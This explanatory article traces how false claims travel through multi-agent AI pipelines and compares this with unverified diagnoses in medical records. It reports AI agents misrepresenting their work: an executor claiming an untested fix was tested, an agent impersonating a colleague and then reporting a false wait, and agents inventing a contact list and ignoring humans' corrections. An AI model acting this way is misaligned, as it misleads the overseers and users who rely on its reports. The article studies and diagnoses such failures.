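# How upstream errors propagate through multi-step AI agent pipelines

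## How an upstream error reaches a later agent

An AI agent pipeline is a series of steps in which agents, language models and ordinary software tools work from one another's outputs. An investment firm might use one to turn annual reports into short briefings. The first step finds the figures, the second does calculations with them, the third writes the text and the fourth reviews it. Because each later step works from earlier output, a mistake in the first step can reach the finished briefing, where it may look nothing like the original mistake.

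An *agent* here is a language model, together with the software around it, that carries out a task by taking steps and using tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's core cycle as planning, acting, observing the result and repeating. It does not count a single call to a model as an agent. Many pipelines combine agents with single model calls, and a false statement passes through either.

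*Upstream* means earlier in the pipeline than a given step, and *downstream* means later. A *handoff* is the point at which one step's output becomes another step's input. That output may be a paragraph of prose, a form with named fields, or a file in a shared folder that another agent opens later. An *inherited claim* is a statement that a step receives from upstream rather than establishing itself. If the claim is false, or no longer true, it is an *inherited error*. For example, a price can change after one agent looks it up and before another agent uses it.

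A claim can be passed along with its *provenance*, which is a record of where it came from and what has happened to it since, and its *verification status*, which records whether anyone or anything has checked it, how, and with what result. A figure can be traced to an exact page and table without ever having been checked. *Re-examination* means testing an inherited claim against evidence before relying on it. A *checkpoint* is a point at which a person or a program checks claims before work continues. Engineers often also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of an agent's state, but "saved state" is a safer name for that, because the copy preserves false claims along with true ones.

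### One figure through four steps

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a false cost figure that becomes a growth rate, then an explanation, then an approved conclusion. The invented example below follows the same pattern.

A table in a ferry company's annual report lists maintenance spending of £4.0 million in 2023 and £4.2 million in 2024. The column beside the 2024 figure lists that year's budget, £5.2 million.

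*Extract.* The first agent takes the 2024 figure from the budget column and passes on "maintenance spending: £4.0m in 2023, £5.2m in 2024". It has the annual report in its input, so it could catch the error by rechecking the column headings. Searching the report for "5.2" would not reveal the error, because the number does appear there, as the amount budgeted.

In the calculation step, the second agent receives two labeled figures and calculates a rise of 30%, when the true rise is 5%. It can check its own arithmetic, the units and the order of the years. It might also flag 30% as a large jump for a ferry operator, but such jumps do happen, and the agent can't tell from its input whether this one did.

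The third agent receives the figures and the growth rate, with an instruction to explain the year's costs. It writes that maintenance costs rose 30% because an ageing fleet needed heavier repairs. The agent could recalculate the growth rate, but it could not check the claim about the fleet because no step has supplied evidence for it. The draft now contains a second false claim, which would remain even if the original figure were corrected.

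The fourth agent reviews the draft and sees nothing else. It approves the text because the percentage agrees with the two figures and the explanation agrees with the percentage. The approval is correct as a judgement of internal consistency. But the misreading is now part of an approved briefing, although no step has checked the briefing against the table.

Singh and Pawar tested a pipeline of this kind using *injected errors*, mistakes that experimenters insert on purpose so they can track them downstream. Working with questions about US company filings, they altered 346 figures just after the first step, typically shifting dollar amounts by 15 to 40%. They then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to act as an auditor and flag suspicious claims in each step's output, also without the source documents. It caught 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the last agent's. More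 than half of that drop came at the first handoff, where raw figures became calculations.

These percentages will become outdated, since GPT-4o is an old model and a newer one, Qwen3.5, caught 87.0% at the first step. The underlying difficulty is less likely to go away, because even a very good reader has little basis for spotting a plausible wrong number with nothing to compare it against. Singh and Pawar call the loss near-irreversible, which is right for agents that see only the previous agent's text but too strong otherwise. If the ferry reviewer had the annual report, it could find the error by checking a table. But even having the correct figures doesn't fully solve the problem. A simple number-matching program that had them still did worse on the final text than on the first output (67.1% against 91.9%), because later steps had turned many of the numbers into something else.

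### What can happen to an inherited error

A downstream step can *repeat* an inherited error, as when £5.2 million passes unchanged from one agent to the next in the ferry pipeline. It can *transform* the error into a new false claim, such as the 30% rise. It can *correct* the error, as it would if the calculating agent opened the annual report and restored the £4.2 million figure. Or it can *drop* the error, as when the writer leaves maintenance out of the briefing to save space and the mistake disappears unnoticed.

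An error that changes form between steps is hard to trace, because searching the final output for the original mistake finds nothing. A false statement can even turn into a file. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that found the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

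*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data analyses, has a usable rule for deciding whether a false output is an inherited error. It counts a wrong answer as a "cascade error" only if the step used the wrong upstream result, made no obvious new mistake, and would probably have been right if the upstream result had been right. The 30% rise meets all three conditions, but the ageing fleet explanation does not, because the writer made up that cause and might well have made one up for a 5% rise too.

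A step's *adoption rate* is the share of inherited errors that it repeats or builds on, and its *correction rate* is the share that it replaces with the truth. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a step can also drop errors. A summariser that throws away half of its input will have a fairly low adoption rate even if it never corrects anything.

Multi-agent systems recover from many errors, but later agents can't be relied on to catch an error that has been passed to them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), says that an agent typically accepts flawed input uncritically. *MASIF* (2026) examined 1,930 step-level failures in multi-agent runs with a known outcome and found that the system absorbed or repaired 72.2%, while the other 27.8% spread unresolved. A different, non-managing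 agent downstream repaired the error in only 1.4% of cases, and a managing agent intervened in 9.8%. In the remaining recoveries, the agent that made the mistake fixed it itself, or the mistake turned out not to matter. The high overall recovery rate is therefore compatible with agents typically accepting flawed input.

A step sometimes does the reverse and makes a correct claim wrong. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, defines both cases for multiple-choice questions. A step *repairs* when it receives a wrong answer and gives the right one, and it *harms* when it receives the right answer and gives a wrong one.

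In Barrak's tests on 127 programming questions, a chain of three Gemini 2.5 Pro steps scored 99.2%. Replacing the last step with GPT-4o lowered the score to 71.7%, close to the 69.3% that GPT-4o scored alone. GPT-4o must have overwritten many correct answers, roughly as if it had started from scratch. A structured handoff between the same three models brought the score back to 98.4%. These are older models, and the questions had one-letter answers, but an added reviewing step can introduce errors in other pipelines too.

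Coding agents show the same problem on longer tasks. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to a program one after another. In 7.3% of the runs in which every stage passed its own tests, the finished program failed the tests for the whole chain because later edits had broken earlier work. More often, a defect from an earlier stage made at least one later stage fail, which happened in 52.9% of runs.

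### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study system dependability distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error. An undetected error is *latent*.

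In the ferry pipeline, the fault is whatever made the first agent read the wrong column, perhaps a conversion to plain text that scrambled the headings. The error is the £5.2 million figure in the pipeline's working data, and the failure occurs when the client receives a false briefing. The same terms apply at each handoff, where one component's failure becomes an external fault for the next, as when the first agent passes its wrong output to the second. An investigator who asks where things went wrong therefore has to say which part of the system they mean.

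An agent's mistake can leave an error in its state that causes a failure much later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. This took only a few actions, but it left a false record in the agent's state that Alex had received the question. The error stayed there for the remaining 81 turns, while the agent reported that it was waiting for Alex's reply, and the run ended with nothing done.

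Not every error leads to a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the system has redundancy, such as a second source for the same fact, and on whether later work ever needs the faulty part of the state. A pipeline can correct an error if it has redundancy, and it drops the error if no later step needs the faulty state.

They also define trust as "accepted dependence", which requires no view about what goes on inside a model. The less provision one component makes for another's failures, the more it trusts that component. By this measure the calculating agent trusts the extracting agent completely, because it has no access to the annual report, and a line in its prompt telling it to be sceptical would not reduce that trust.

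In the same vocabulary, a malicious external fault is an attack, and this includes text planted to mislead an agent. The subject here is accidents, which need no adversary. Singh and Pawar point out that agents that follow their instructions faithfully can carry a false figure through to the end.

### Why ordinary software checks miss a false statement

Conventional programs protect their handoffs mostly by checking the form of the data. A type check confirms that a field meant for a number holds a number. A completeness check looks for missing values. An exception halts the program when an operation fails, such as opening a missing file. The ferry figure passes all of these because it is a number, it is present, and it crashed nothing. It would also pass a range check that rejected absurd amounts.

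Such checks are still useful against omissions. In an example from the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, a chatbot passes a travel request to a booking agent as free text and leaves out the departure airport, so the booking agent assumes one and gets it wrong. If the request is instead a form with named fields, the booking agent can see that the airport is missing and asks for it. But if the chatbot had entered the wrong airport, the form would have looked complete. Wang and colleagues describe a similar limit for stored data. An integrity check can confirm that an item hasn't changed since an agent saved it, but the item may have been false from the start, which can only be determined by examining its origin and meaning.

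Language models can also turn an error that ordinary checks would catch into one that they cannot. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system that condensed some 290 notes into a nightly digest. One malformed character spoiled a request, and the server returned an HTTP 400 error, a standard code for a request it cannot process. A logging mistake then put the error messages into the store where the next model expected research findings. The model turned the messages into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. The system's tests, which numbered 4,286 by June 2026, all passed.

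Wu calls this behaviour *fail-plausible*. The evidence comes from one system with one operator, and Wu collected only incidents that the automated checks had missed, so it cannot show how often such checks succeed. The error first appeared as an error code, which conventional software handles well. Once a model had written it up as industry news, only a reader who knew that there was no crisis could have objected. The most important repair was a single change that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel, so that they could no longer reach the model as data.

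### Diagnostic momentum

Clinical handoffs have a version of this problem called diagnostic momentum, the tendency of a diagnostic label to gain acceptance as it passes between clinicians, without new evidence. *Diagnostic overshadowing*, an analysis of how physical symptoms get attributed to mental illness, describes two related habits of thought. Anchoring is relying on a first impression even after contrary information arrives, and premature closure is ceasing to investigate once there is an initial diagnosis. A doctor can do either of these alone, but diagnostic momentum requires a second clinician who receives the label from the first, often through a written note, which makes it the closest human counterpart to an inherited error.

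## What happens to unverified diagnoses in medical records

A diagnosis gathers diagnostic momentum only if someone records it without confirming it, it is carried forward in the record, a later clinician relies on it, and nobody removes it. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but mostly in different patients and hospitals. None of the studies below followed one diagnosis through all four steps, so the full chain is an inference from its parts, and the evidence for some parts is much stronger than for others.

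### How unconfirmed labels get in

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a useful example because there is an inexpensive, objective test for it. COPD is a lasting narrowing of the airways, and smoking is its leading cause. Doctors confirm it with spirometry, a test in which the patient blows into a machine as hard as possible. If less than 70% of the breath comes out in the first second, even after a drug that opens the airways, the patient has an obstruction. Reviewers can therefore check whether a patient's medical record contains a test result that supports the diagnosis.

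Wilshire, Fuller and colleagues (2020), in *Electronic Medical Record Inaccuracies*, searched the records of 2,834 people referred to three lung cancer screening programmes in the north-western United States. They found a term for obstructive lung disease in 840 records. In 571 of these (68%), nothing in the record supported the term: 489 had no lung function test, and 82 had one that showed no obstruction.

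The 82 labels conflict with evidence in the same record and are probably false. The other 489 are unverified, and nobody knows how many are false. The researchers did not look for tests at other institutions, and they counted a diagnosis as unsubstantiated even if the record mentioned an earlier test but didn't include the result. Some of these labels may therefore have had good evidence that never reached the record, but a clinician reading it can't tell which ones.

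Most of the unsubstantiated labels (83%) first appeared on the problem list, a standing list of the patient's conditions, and only 1% first appeared in a clinical note. A note can explain the reasons for a diagnosis and any doubts about it, but a list entry is usually just a term. Software also reads these lists, and hospitals use fields in the record to trigger automatic screening alerts. One set of US guidelines had added COPD to the risk factors that can qualify a person for lung cancer screening. A COPD label unsupported by testing could therefore lead to an unnecessary scan, although Wilshire and colleagues did not count how often that happened.

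Labels can also be missing. Among the 1,994 people with no such term in their records, only 223 had a lung function test on file, and 57 of those tests, about one in four, met the definition of COPD. The rate in the whole group was probably lower, because doctors tend to test people they already suspect of having a disease, but the lack of a diagnosis on the problem list was still not good evidence of healthy lungs.

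Finding out how many recorded diagnoses are false requires testing the patients again. In *Reevaluation of Diagnosis in Adults With Physician-Diagnosed Asthma*, Aaron, Vandemheen and colleagues (2017) retested adults in ten Canadian cities who said a physician had diagnosed them with asthma in the past five years. They found participants by dialing random phone numbers, then tapered them off their asthma drugs over four visits while repeating the breathing tests. They ruled out current asthma in 203 of the 613 people they could fully evaluate (33.1%), and 181 of those 203 still showed no sign of it a year later. Twelve participants had a serious heart or lung condition that doctors had mistaken for asthma. An earlier Canadian study with a similar design, described in *(Correcting) misdiagnoses of asthma*, excluded asthma in 150 of 496 people (30%).

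Some of the 203 may have had asthma that later went away, rather than an initial misdiagnosis. The next clinician inherits an incorrect label either way. Better testing at the start would reduce misdiagnoses, but catching remissions calls for a date on the diagnosis and a later retest.

A missing test is only weak evidence that a diagnosis is false. Aaron and colleagues found that 43.8% of the people without current asthma had had their airflow tested at the original diagnosis, compared with 55.6% of those whose asthma they confirmed. So nearly half of the confirmed diagnoses had also originally been made without this test.

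Published figures for COPD diagnoses also differ widely, probably mostly because some studies count unverified diagnoses and others count false ones. *Exploring the causes of COPD misdiagnosis in primary care* (Patel, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 1,458 British patients with a COPD label, and a team of lung specialists, general practitioners (GPs) and nurses agreed that 206 of them (14%) were misdiagnosed. Wilshire and colleagues' 68% is the share of labels with no supporting evidence in the file. The patients also came from different countries and health systems, so the two figures would differ somewhat even if both studies had used the same measure.

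Even a "confirmed" diagnosis may have no test result behind it. Moloney, Digby and colleagues (2023), in *Primary care asthma surveillance*, report that fewer than half of people with an asthma diagnosis get objective confirmation within two years. In a single-centre study of primary care records, *Impact of a Novel Electronic Medical Record–Integrated Electronic Form* (2025), only 72 patients in the baseline group (31.3%) had confirmed asthma. Seven of them counted as confirmed because a specialist had made the diagnosis, with no test result on file. That rule may be sensible, but a later reader who sees only the word "confirmed" can't tell whether the diagnosis rests on a test or a specialist's opinion.

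### Copying from note to note

Clinicians can repeat a diagnosis in an electronic record with a few keystrokes, by pasting passages from earlier notes or carrying a whole note forward and editing it. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, measured copying in the medical intensive care unit of one US academic hospital. The record software logs the source of each character in a note, so they could sort the text of 60,127 daily notes from 2017 to 2022 into copied, templated and directly entered. Residents, the doctors in training who write most of that unit's notes, copied 42% of their text in 2017 and 56% in 2022. The share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%.

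One reviewer then compared the copied passages in 173 of the residents' notes from 2022 with test results, medication records and signed orders. The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%). One copied passage stated that a patient's blood oxygen measurement had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. The measurement had since fallen, and the team had restarted the drug.

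The 86% figure makes copying look worse than the details do. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as a plan that didn't mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 28% contradicted what had happened, and 11% were outdated statements. Only the outdated statements became more common as the copied share of the note rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Omissions did not rise with the copied share, even though a plan copied from yesterday can't mention a drug started today.

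The categories overlap a little. Grattan and colleagues classified a two-day-old "No new imaging" as a contradiction, although it was presumably true when someone first wrote it. The true share of outdated statements may therefore be higher than 11%.

The study also had no comparison group. The reviewer examined only copied text, with the rest masked, so the study can't show whether residents make fewer errors when they type. No second reviewer checked the judgements, and Grattan and colleagues did not study whether any of the errors mattered to a patient. The errors they found mostly concerned treatment plans rather than unconfirmed diagnoses. For diagnostic momentum, the more useful result is that 46% of the reviewed notes contained text from another author. A reader who sees the same diagnosis in two doctors' notes may take it as the opinion of both, although the second may only have pasted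 what the first wrote. The software's log doesn't fully solve this, because it can attribute a passage to someone who copied it instead of its original author.

For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and medical students at the institution where Grattan and colleagues work. All of them said that copying can make notes less accurate, and some described people copying a colleague's text without naming the source or checking it. The interviewees still wanted to keep the tool, which one called "a survival mechanism". They also pointed out that pasting a radiology report word for word preserves what the radiologist wrote, while a summary may garble it.

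That advantage also applies to agents. The ferry company's wrong maintenance figure would have been easier to trace if it had been copied exactly instead of turned into a percentage. Copying causes harm when a statement that was true on Monday is still there on Thursday without a date.

Several interviewees blamed their workload for copying, and one said they copied more when they were busier. The intensive care data only slightly support this. Grattan and colleagues measured each resident's daily workload by the number of notes they had to write, and its correlation with the copied share of text was 0.07. The correlation with templated text was higher, at 0.23. Residents in that unit may always be busy, or copying may have become routine even on quiet days.

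### How a label affects the next clinician

A false diagnosis in a record does little damage unless somebody relies on it. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) used a randomised trial to test whether clinicians rely on a wrong diagnosis. Each participant saw a simulated patient who was having a heart attack. The patient was a mannequin with a pulse, voiced by a human operator. He said his family doctor had told him to go to hospital and had called the problem an emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), depending on the version. Nothing else about the patient differed. Participants had four minutes to assess him, or five if they had received the wrong diagnosis.

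Of the medical students, 48 of the 52 who received no diagnosis (92%) recognised the heart attack, compared with 14 of the 52 who received a wrong one (27%). Among physicians the figures were 20 of 21 (95%) and 15 of 23 (65%). Participants counted as correct even if they mentioned a heart attack as just one possibility.

The trial resembles an experiment with an injected error, so the measures for pipelines apply to it. Of the 52 students, 31 gave the family doctor's diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, as their own conclusion, an adoption rate of 60%. The physicians' adoption rate was 26% (6 of 23), which the paper's abstract misprints as 19%. The correction rate was 27% for students and 65% for physicians. The remaining participants rejected the family doctor's diagnosis but didn't reach the right one.

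Six of the eight physicians who gave a wrong diagnosis had still ordered a 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that would very likely have revealed the heart attack. If ordering an ECG counts as a success, 91% of the physicians given the wrong label succeeded, compared with 100% of those who weren't given it, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 14 of the 38 misled students ordered an ECG. Ordering one for anyone with chest pain works as a check even when the doctor believes the wrong diagnosis.

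Students given the wrong diagnosis had an extra minute but asked no more questions than those given no diagnosis, and typically only one of their questions probed for signs of an embolism. Their tests and treatments followed the diagnosis they were given. Of the 52, 22 requested a blood test for clots, which nobody in the group without a diagnosis did, and only four gave nitroglycerin, a heart drug, compared with 25 in that group. The students who avoided the error knew no more medicine than those who didn't, but they were more likely to have asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread. Students who knew from the textbook that these are signs of a heart attack were no more likely to ask.

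A correct label also reduced questioning, from a median of seven questions to five. So students checked less whenever they started with a diagnosis, and this did no harm when the diagnosis was right.

The trial covers one scenario at one centre. Meyer and colleagues also stopped the physician part at 44 people instead of the planned 80, after an interim analysis crossed a preset threshold. Trials that stop early for a clear result tend to exaggerate the effect, so the physicians' drop from 95% to 65% may be too large, though this problem doesn't affect the students' result.

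Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) got a different result in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*. They gave medical interns in the Netherlands six cases written as referral letters. Two letters suggested the right diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one, and two gave only the main complaint. Among the 39 interns analyzed, average accuracy was 0.46 with no suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one, differences that could be due to chance. The suggestions did reduce the average number of alternative diagnoses the interns listed, from 1.85 with no suggestion to 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one.

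Staal and colleagues think that inexperience may have protected the interns, because beginners reason more deliberately and rely less on recognising patterns. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Meyer's trial, in which students were much easier to mislead than physicians.

How the participants got their evidence may be a better explanation. The interns had a letter that already contained the findings, so a wrong suggestion at the end couldn't remove any of them, and they had no time limit. Meyer's participants had to gather the evidence themselves by asking questions under time pressure, and the label influenced what they asked and which tests they ordered. If this is right, a wrong label causes most of its harm while the reader is still deciding what to look at. Neither study tested this directly, and the two differed in many other ways.

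The Dutch study also had less chance of detecting an effect. Its interns were right only about half the time without any suggestion, so a misleading letter could lower their accuracy less, and the results for single cases varied widely. For the patient with a painful leg, interns did much better with the wrong suggestion (73%) than with none (31%), which is surely noise. Staal and colleagues scored accuracy but did not report how often interns repeated the wrong suggestion, so there is no adoption rate to compare with Meyer's.

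The difference between the two set-ups is worth taking seriously when building a pipeline, even though the explanation for it is unproven. An agent that receives the source documents along with an upstream conclusion is in the interns' position. An agent that already has the conclusion in its prompt when it chooses which files to open or which searches to run is more like Meyer's students.

Both studies cover a single handoff, so they don't test whether acceptance of a label grows as it passes from one clinician to the next, as the term "diagnostic momentum" implies. Meyer's trial shows that a second clinician often adopts the first clinician's label, but testing for growth would require comparing the third or fourth clinician with the second. The little evidence here on certainty suggests no growth, as Staal's interns rated their confidence at about 6 out of 10 with or without a suggestion.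 Acceptance could still grow if the second clinician recorded the inherited diagnosis as their own conclusion, because the third would then see two apparently separate judgements where there was only one.

### Why clinicians leave old labels alone

Patel and colleagues asked why false COPD labels had survived in British general practice, sometimes for a decade. They first reviewed the notes of the 206 misdiagnosed patients with the patients' own GPs or nurses. A clinician had done the breathing test but misread it in 59% of cases, and nobody had used the test in 18%. A system that only checked whether a test was on file would have accepted most of these false labels.

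Patel and colleagues then interviewed 21 health professionals and 8 of the patients. Nurses usually carry out the yearly COPD review, including the breathing test, and they sometimes saw normal results in patients with a COPD label. They didn't challenge the label because a doctor had assigned it and they saw their own job as monitoring the disease. The researchers attributed this to hierarchy between the professions. They interviewed only three practice nurses, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It is consistent with the fact that patients kept the label through years of tests that didn't support it.

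Other interviewees gave less social reasons. One GP said that once a patient has a COPD diagnosis, "we sort of forget that there can be other things". A respiratory nurse found it hard to tell from the record when and where a diagnosis had been made, which is a loss of provenance. Another GP described patients whose COPD seemed so obvious that the breathing test was done only to "tick a box" for the scheme that pays practices for meeting care targets. In that case the test is a checkpoint whose result can't change the diagnosis.

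Specialists examined 99 of the misdiagnosed patients further. They found normal breathing tests in 41, asthma in 40 and lung cancer in one. Of the 40 with asthma, 24 already had asthma in their records next to the COPD label. Some clinicians had been unsure which disease the patient had, so they treated both to be safe. The record kept both labels but didn't show that they had begun as alternatives.

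It also takes more work to remove a diagnosis than to add one. A doctor can add asthma to a problem list in seconds, but Aaron and colleagues needed four visits to rule it out and another year of follow-up to be sure. A commentary in The Hospitalist calls "undiagnosing" a chronic disease unusual work for a physician and says that patients need teaching and monitoring through the process. Outside a few areas, such as false allergy labels, removing diagnoses is rarely anybody's job. *De-diagnosis and the problem of revisability in adult ADHD and autism* (2026) finds that sociologists have written far more about how people receive diagnoses than about how they lose them.

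Leaving a label unchecked is often reasonable for an individual clinician. In Patel's review, 86% of the COPD labels held up, so a reviewer had to check about seven patients to find one false label. A doctor who retested every inherited diagnosis at every visit would have little time for other work. This becomes a problem when every clinician in the chain leaves the label unchecked and assumes that someone earlier verified it.

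### Notes written by AI scribes

Clinicians increasingly use AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to check and sign. In these notes, a language model writes the first version of the claims that enter the record.

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and graded 356 of its drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of the drafts left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained something the scribe had made up, and 9.3% misused something that a person in the room had said. About two-thirds had no problem worth marking down. In 5.3% of drafts, the physician found an error that they considered a serious risk if nobody corrected it. Some drafts included unverified diagnoses that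 no clinician had made. One stated that a patient had diabetes when the patient did not, and another added a history of osteoporosis with nothing to support it.

The physicians had volunteered for the trial and were grading notes of their own visits. The product is also now more than two years old. More recent figures look much lower at first sight. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) used simulated medication histories to test a scribe that uses video and sound, and found 46 errors in 2,160 data points, about 2%. *Beyond human ears* (2025) mentions studies with invention rates of around 1 to 3%, but warns that researchers define the term very differently.

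Much of the apparent gap comes from whether errors are counted per item or per note. A vendor could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy for a scribe that gets 2% of items wrong, but if each note contains 20 items and errors are independent, about a third of notes will contain at least one error.

Other evidence is less precise but supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six products and found that none was consistently free of errors and all six omitted information. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found such mistakes in Britain's National Health Service, where 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device.

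A scribe can also transcribe a conversation correctly but misrecord what the clinician decided. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an example from Sebastian Fox and colleagues' test of three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. In a mock consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace, but one scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. The same kind of error can turn a diagnosis that a doctor considered and rejected into one that the patient appears to have. Clinicians do seem to find such errors in their drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) analysed drafts from 200 consultations and found that adjusting how certain a diagnosis sounded was one of the five main types of edit.

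AI scribes can repeat other people's errors as well as make their own. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, and had the interpreter make 20 deliberate mistakes. They played the recordings to two scribes in August 2025. One repeated 11 of the mistakes in its notes and the other repeated 12.

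Both scribes received the original speech as well as the interpreter's version, so they always had the correct information. Sometimes they used it, as when one scribe recovered a child's wheezing from the Spanish after the interpreter left it out. But the interpreter's mistakes about what the patient had said reached the notes in 8 of 10 cases for one scribe and 10 of 10 for the other, compared with 3 and 2 of 10 for mistakes about what the clinician had said. Poor speech recognition in Spanish might explain this difference, or the models might give more weight to some speakers than others. Rabotin and colleagues had only the finished notes, so they couldn't tell which.

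In one scripted exchange, access to both versions produced a new error. The clinician asked in English about black stools or bright red blood, both possible signs of bleeding. The interpreter asked only about red blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes recorded that the patient had denied black stools too, apparently because they treated the patient's answer as a reply to the clinician's full question. The percentages are rough because they are based on 20 planted mistakes, and a few cases like this one could count either as inherited errors or as inventions. Still, the study shows that a model may not use the correct source even when it is in the input.

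All these rates describe the scribe's drafts. How many of the errors reach the signed record depends on the clinician's review. The safety case for scribes rests on that review, but there is little evidence about how well it works. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 drafts, and physicians signed 14.9% of them unchanged. Many drafts needed no correction, so this figure alone doesn't show that physicians missed errors. *From authoring to editing* (2026), a proposal for training junior doctors to use scribes, points out that published studies don't measure whether clinicians catch the errors in AI-written notes.

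### How far the comparison with agent pipelines goes

Each stage in the history of an unconfirmed diagnosis has a counterpart in a pipeline of agents.

| Stage | In medical records | In an agent pipeline | Main clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A clinician or an AI scribe records a diagnosis without a confirming test | A step passes on a claim without checking it against a source | Wilshire and colleagues: 68% of obstructive lung disease labels had no supporting test on file |
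| Copying | A clinician pastes old text into a new note, often without its author or date | A step forwards or summarises earlier output and drops its provenance | Grattan and colleagues: 46% of reviewed notes contained another author's text |
| Next reader | A clinician starts from the label and asks fewer questions | A downstream agent builds on the inherited claim | Meyer and colleagues: a wrong label cut correct diagnoses from 92% to 27% in students and from 95% to 65% in physicians |
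| Persistence | Later tests don't fit the label, but nobody has the job of removing it | No step has the task, or the permission, to change an earlier result | Patel and colleagues: nurses saw normal results but left the doctor's label in place |

The comparison helps identify where a pipeline might fail, but it is a poor guide to how often errors survive, because clinicians and agents differ in at least three ways that affect that rate.

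In Meyer's trial, the patient was in the room and would answer any question, so even a badly misled participant could discover the error with one good question. A reviewing agent that receives only a draft can't examine or question a patient, so the physicians' 65% correction rate is probably too high an estimate for it, however capable the model. The rate may be a better estimate for an agent that can open the source documents, although the black stools case shows that access alone isn't enough.

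Clinicians also work under pressures that agents don't share. They have too little time to write all their notes, and they answer to employers and insurers. Grattan and colleagues observe that hospital quality reviews often check whether a note satisfies billing rules rather than whether it is accurate. Remedies such as lighter workloads or encouraging nurses to speak up don't transfer directly to agents, because agents have no clinic to finish or senior colleagues to offend. If an agent fails to re-examine a claim, the cause is more likely to be its instructions, tools or training. Some pipelines do deliberately put an agent in a position like the nurses', for example by letting it comment on a field that only another agent may change. Operators also limit an agent's steps and spending, which creates a kind of time pressure, but they can measure and relax these limits.

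The last difference is that agents are easier to test than people. Meyer and colleagues could not show the same student the same patient twice, because the student would remember the first visit. They needed 52 students in each group to separate the effect of the label from the differences between people. An engineer can save an agent's input and run it with the correct label, the wrong label and no label, changing nothing else. Researchers already run tests of this kind on language models that read charts with unconfirmed diagnoses. The output may vary between runs on the same input, so each version needs several runs. An engineer could also extend the test to a third, fourth and fifth handoff to find out whether acceptance of a false label grows with each one.

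## Tracing where errors enter and how far they travel

The log of an agent run can include every message each agent received, every command it ran and every result that came back, so an investigator can often find the step where a false claim first appeared and follow it to the final output.

### How to read a failed run

The procedure below is a shortened version of the one that Wang and colleagues wrote for their study of failed runs.

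1. Find the visible symptom. This is the step at which a wrong output becomes final, or at which the run stops without an answer.
2. Walk back to the earliest false state. Take the false claim in the symptom, find the step that supplied it, and check whether that step had received it from somewhere else. Sometimes the origin is a bad plan rather than a false statement.
3. List every later step that repeated the claim or built on it, including steps that changed its form.
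4. Look for evidence against the claim anywhere in the log before the symptom, such as a tool's output or another agent's message.
5. Note which agents had that evidence in their input and what they did with it. An agent may have acted on it, mentioned it and carried on, or never mentioned it.

Each answer should point to a particular step or line of the log, so that a second reader can check it.

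Wang and colleagues describe a run in which HyperAgent had to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A slider on a chart was blocking input to the chart's other controls. In HyperAgent, a planning agent hands work to agents that search, edit and run code. After the edit, an executing agent had to test the repair.

The symptom is the planner's final statement that the solution "has been tested". The log contains no completed test, so the statement is false whether or not the repair works.

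The planner took that claim from the executor's report, in which the executor concluded that the problem "has been resolved". The executor had run a test script it wrote, but the script opened a chart window that somebody had to operate by hand, and nobody did. The only output was a routine message about fonts. In its report, the executor put this message next to the steps for operating the chart and the result one would hope to see. The false claim enters in this report, since the log contains no earlier claim that a test took place.

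The planner reused the result only a few times. It thanked the executor "for running the test", accepted the result and ended the task because of it.

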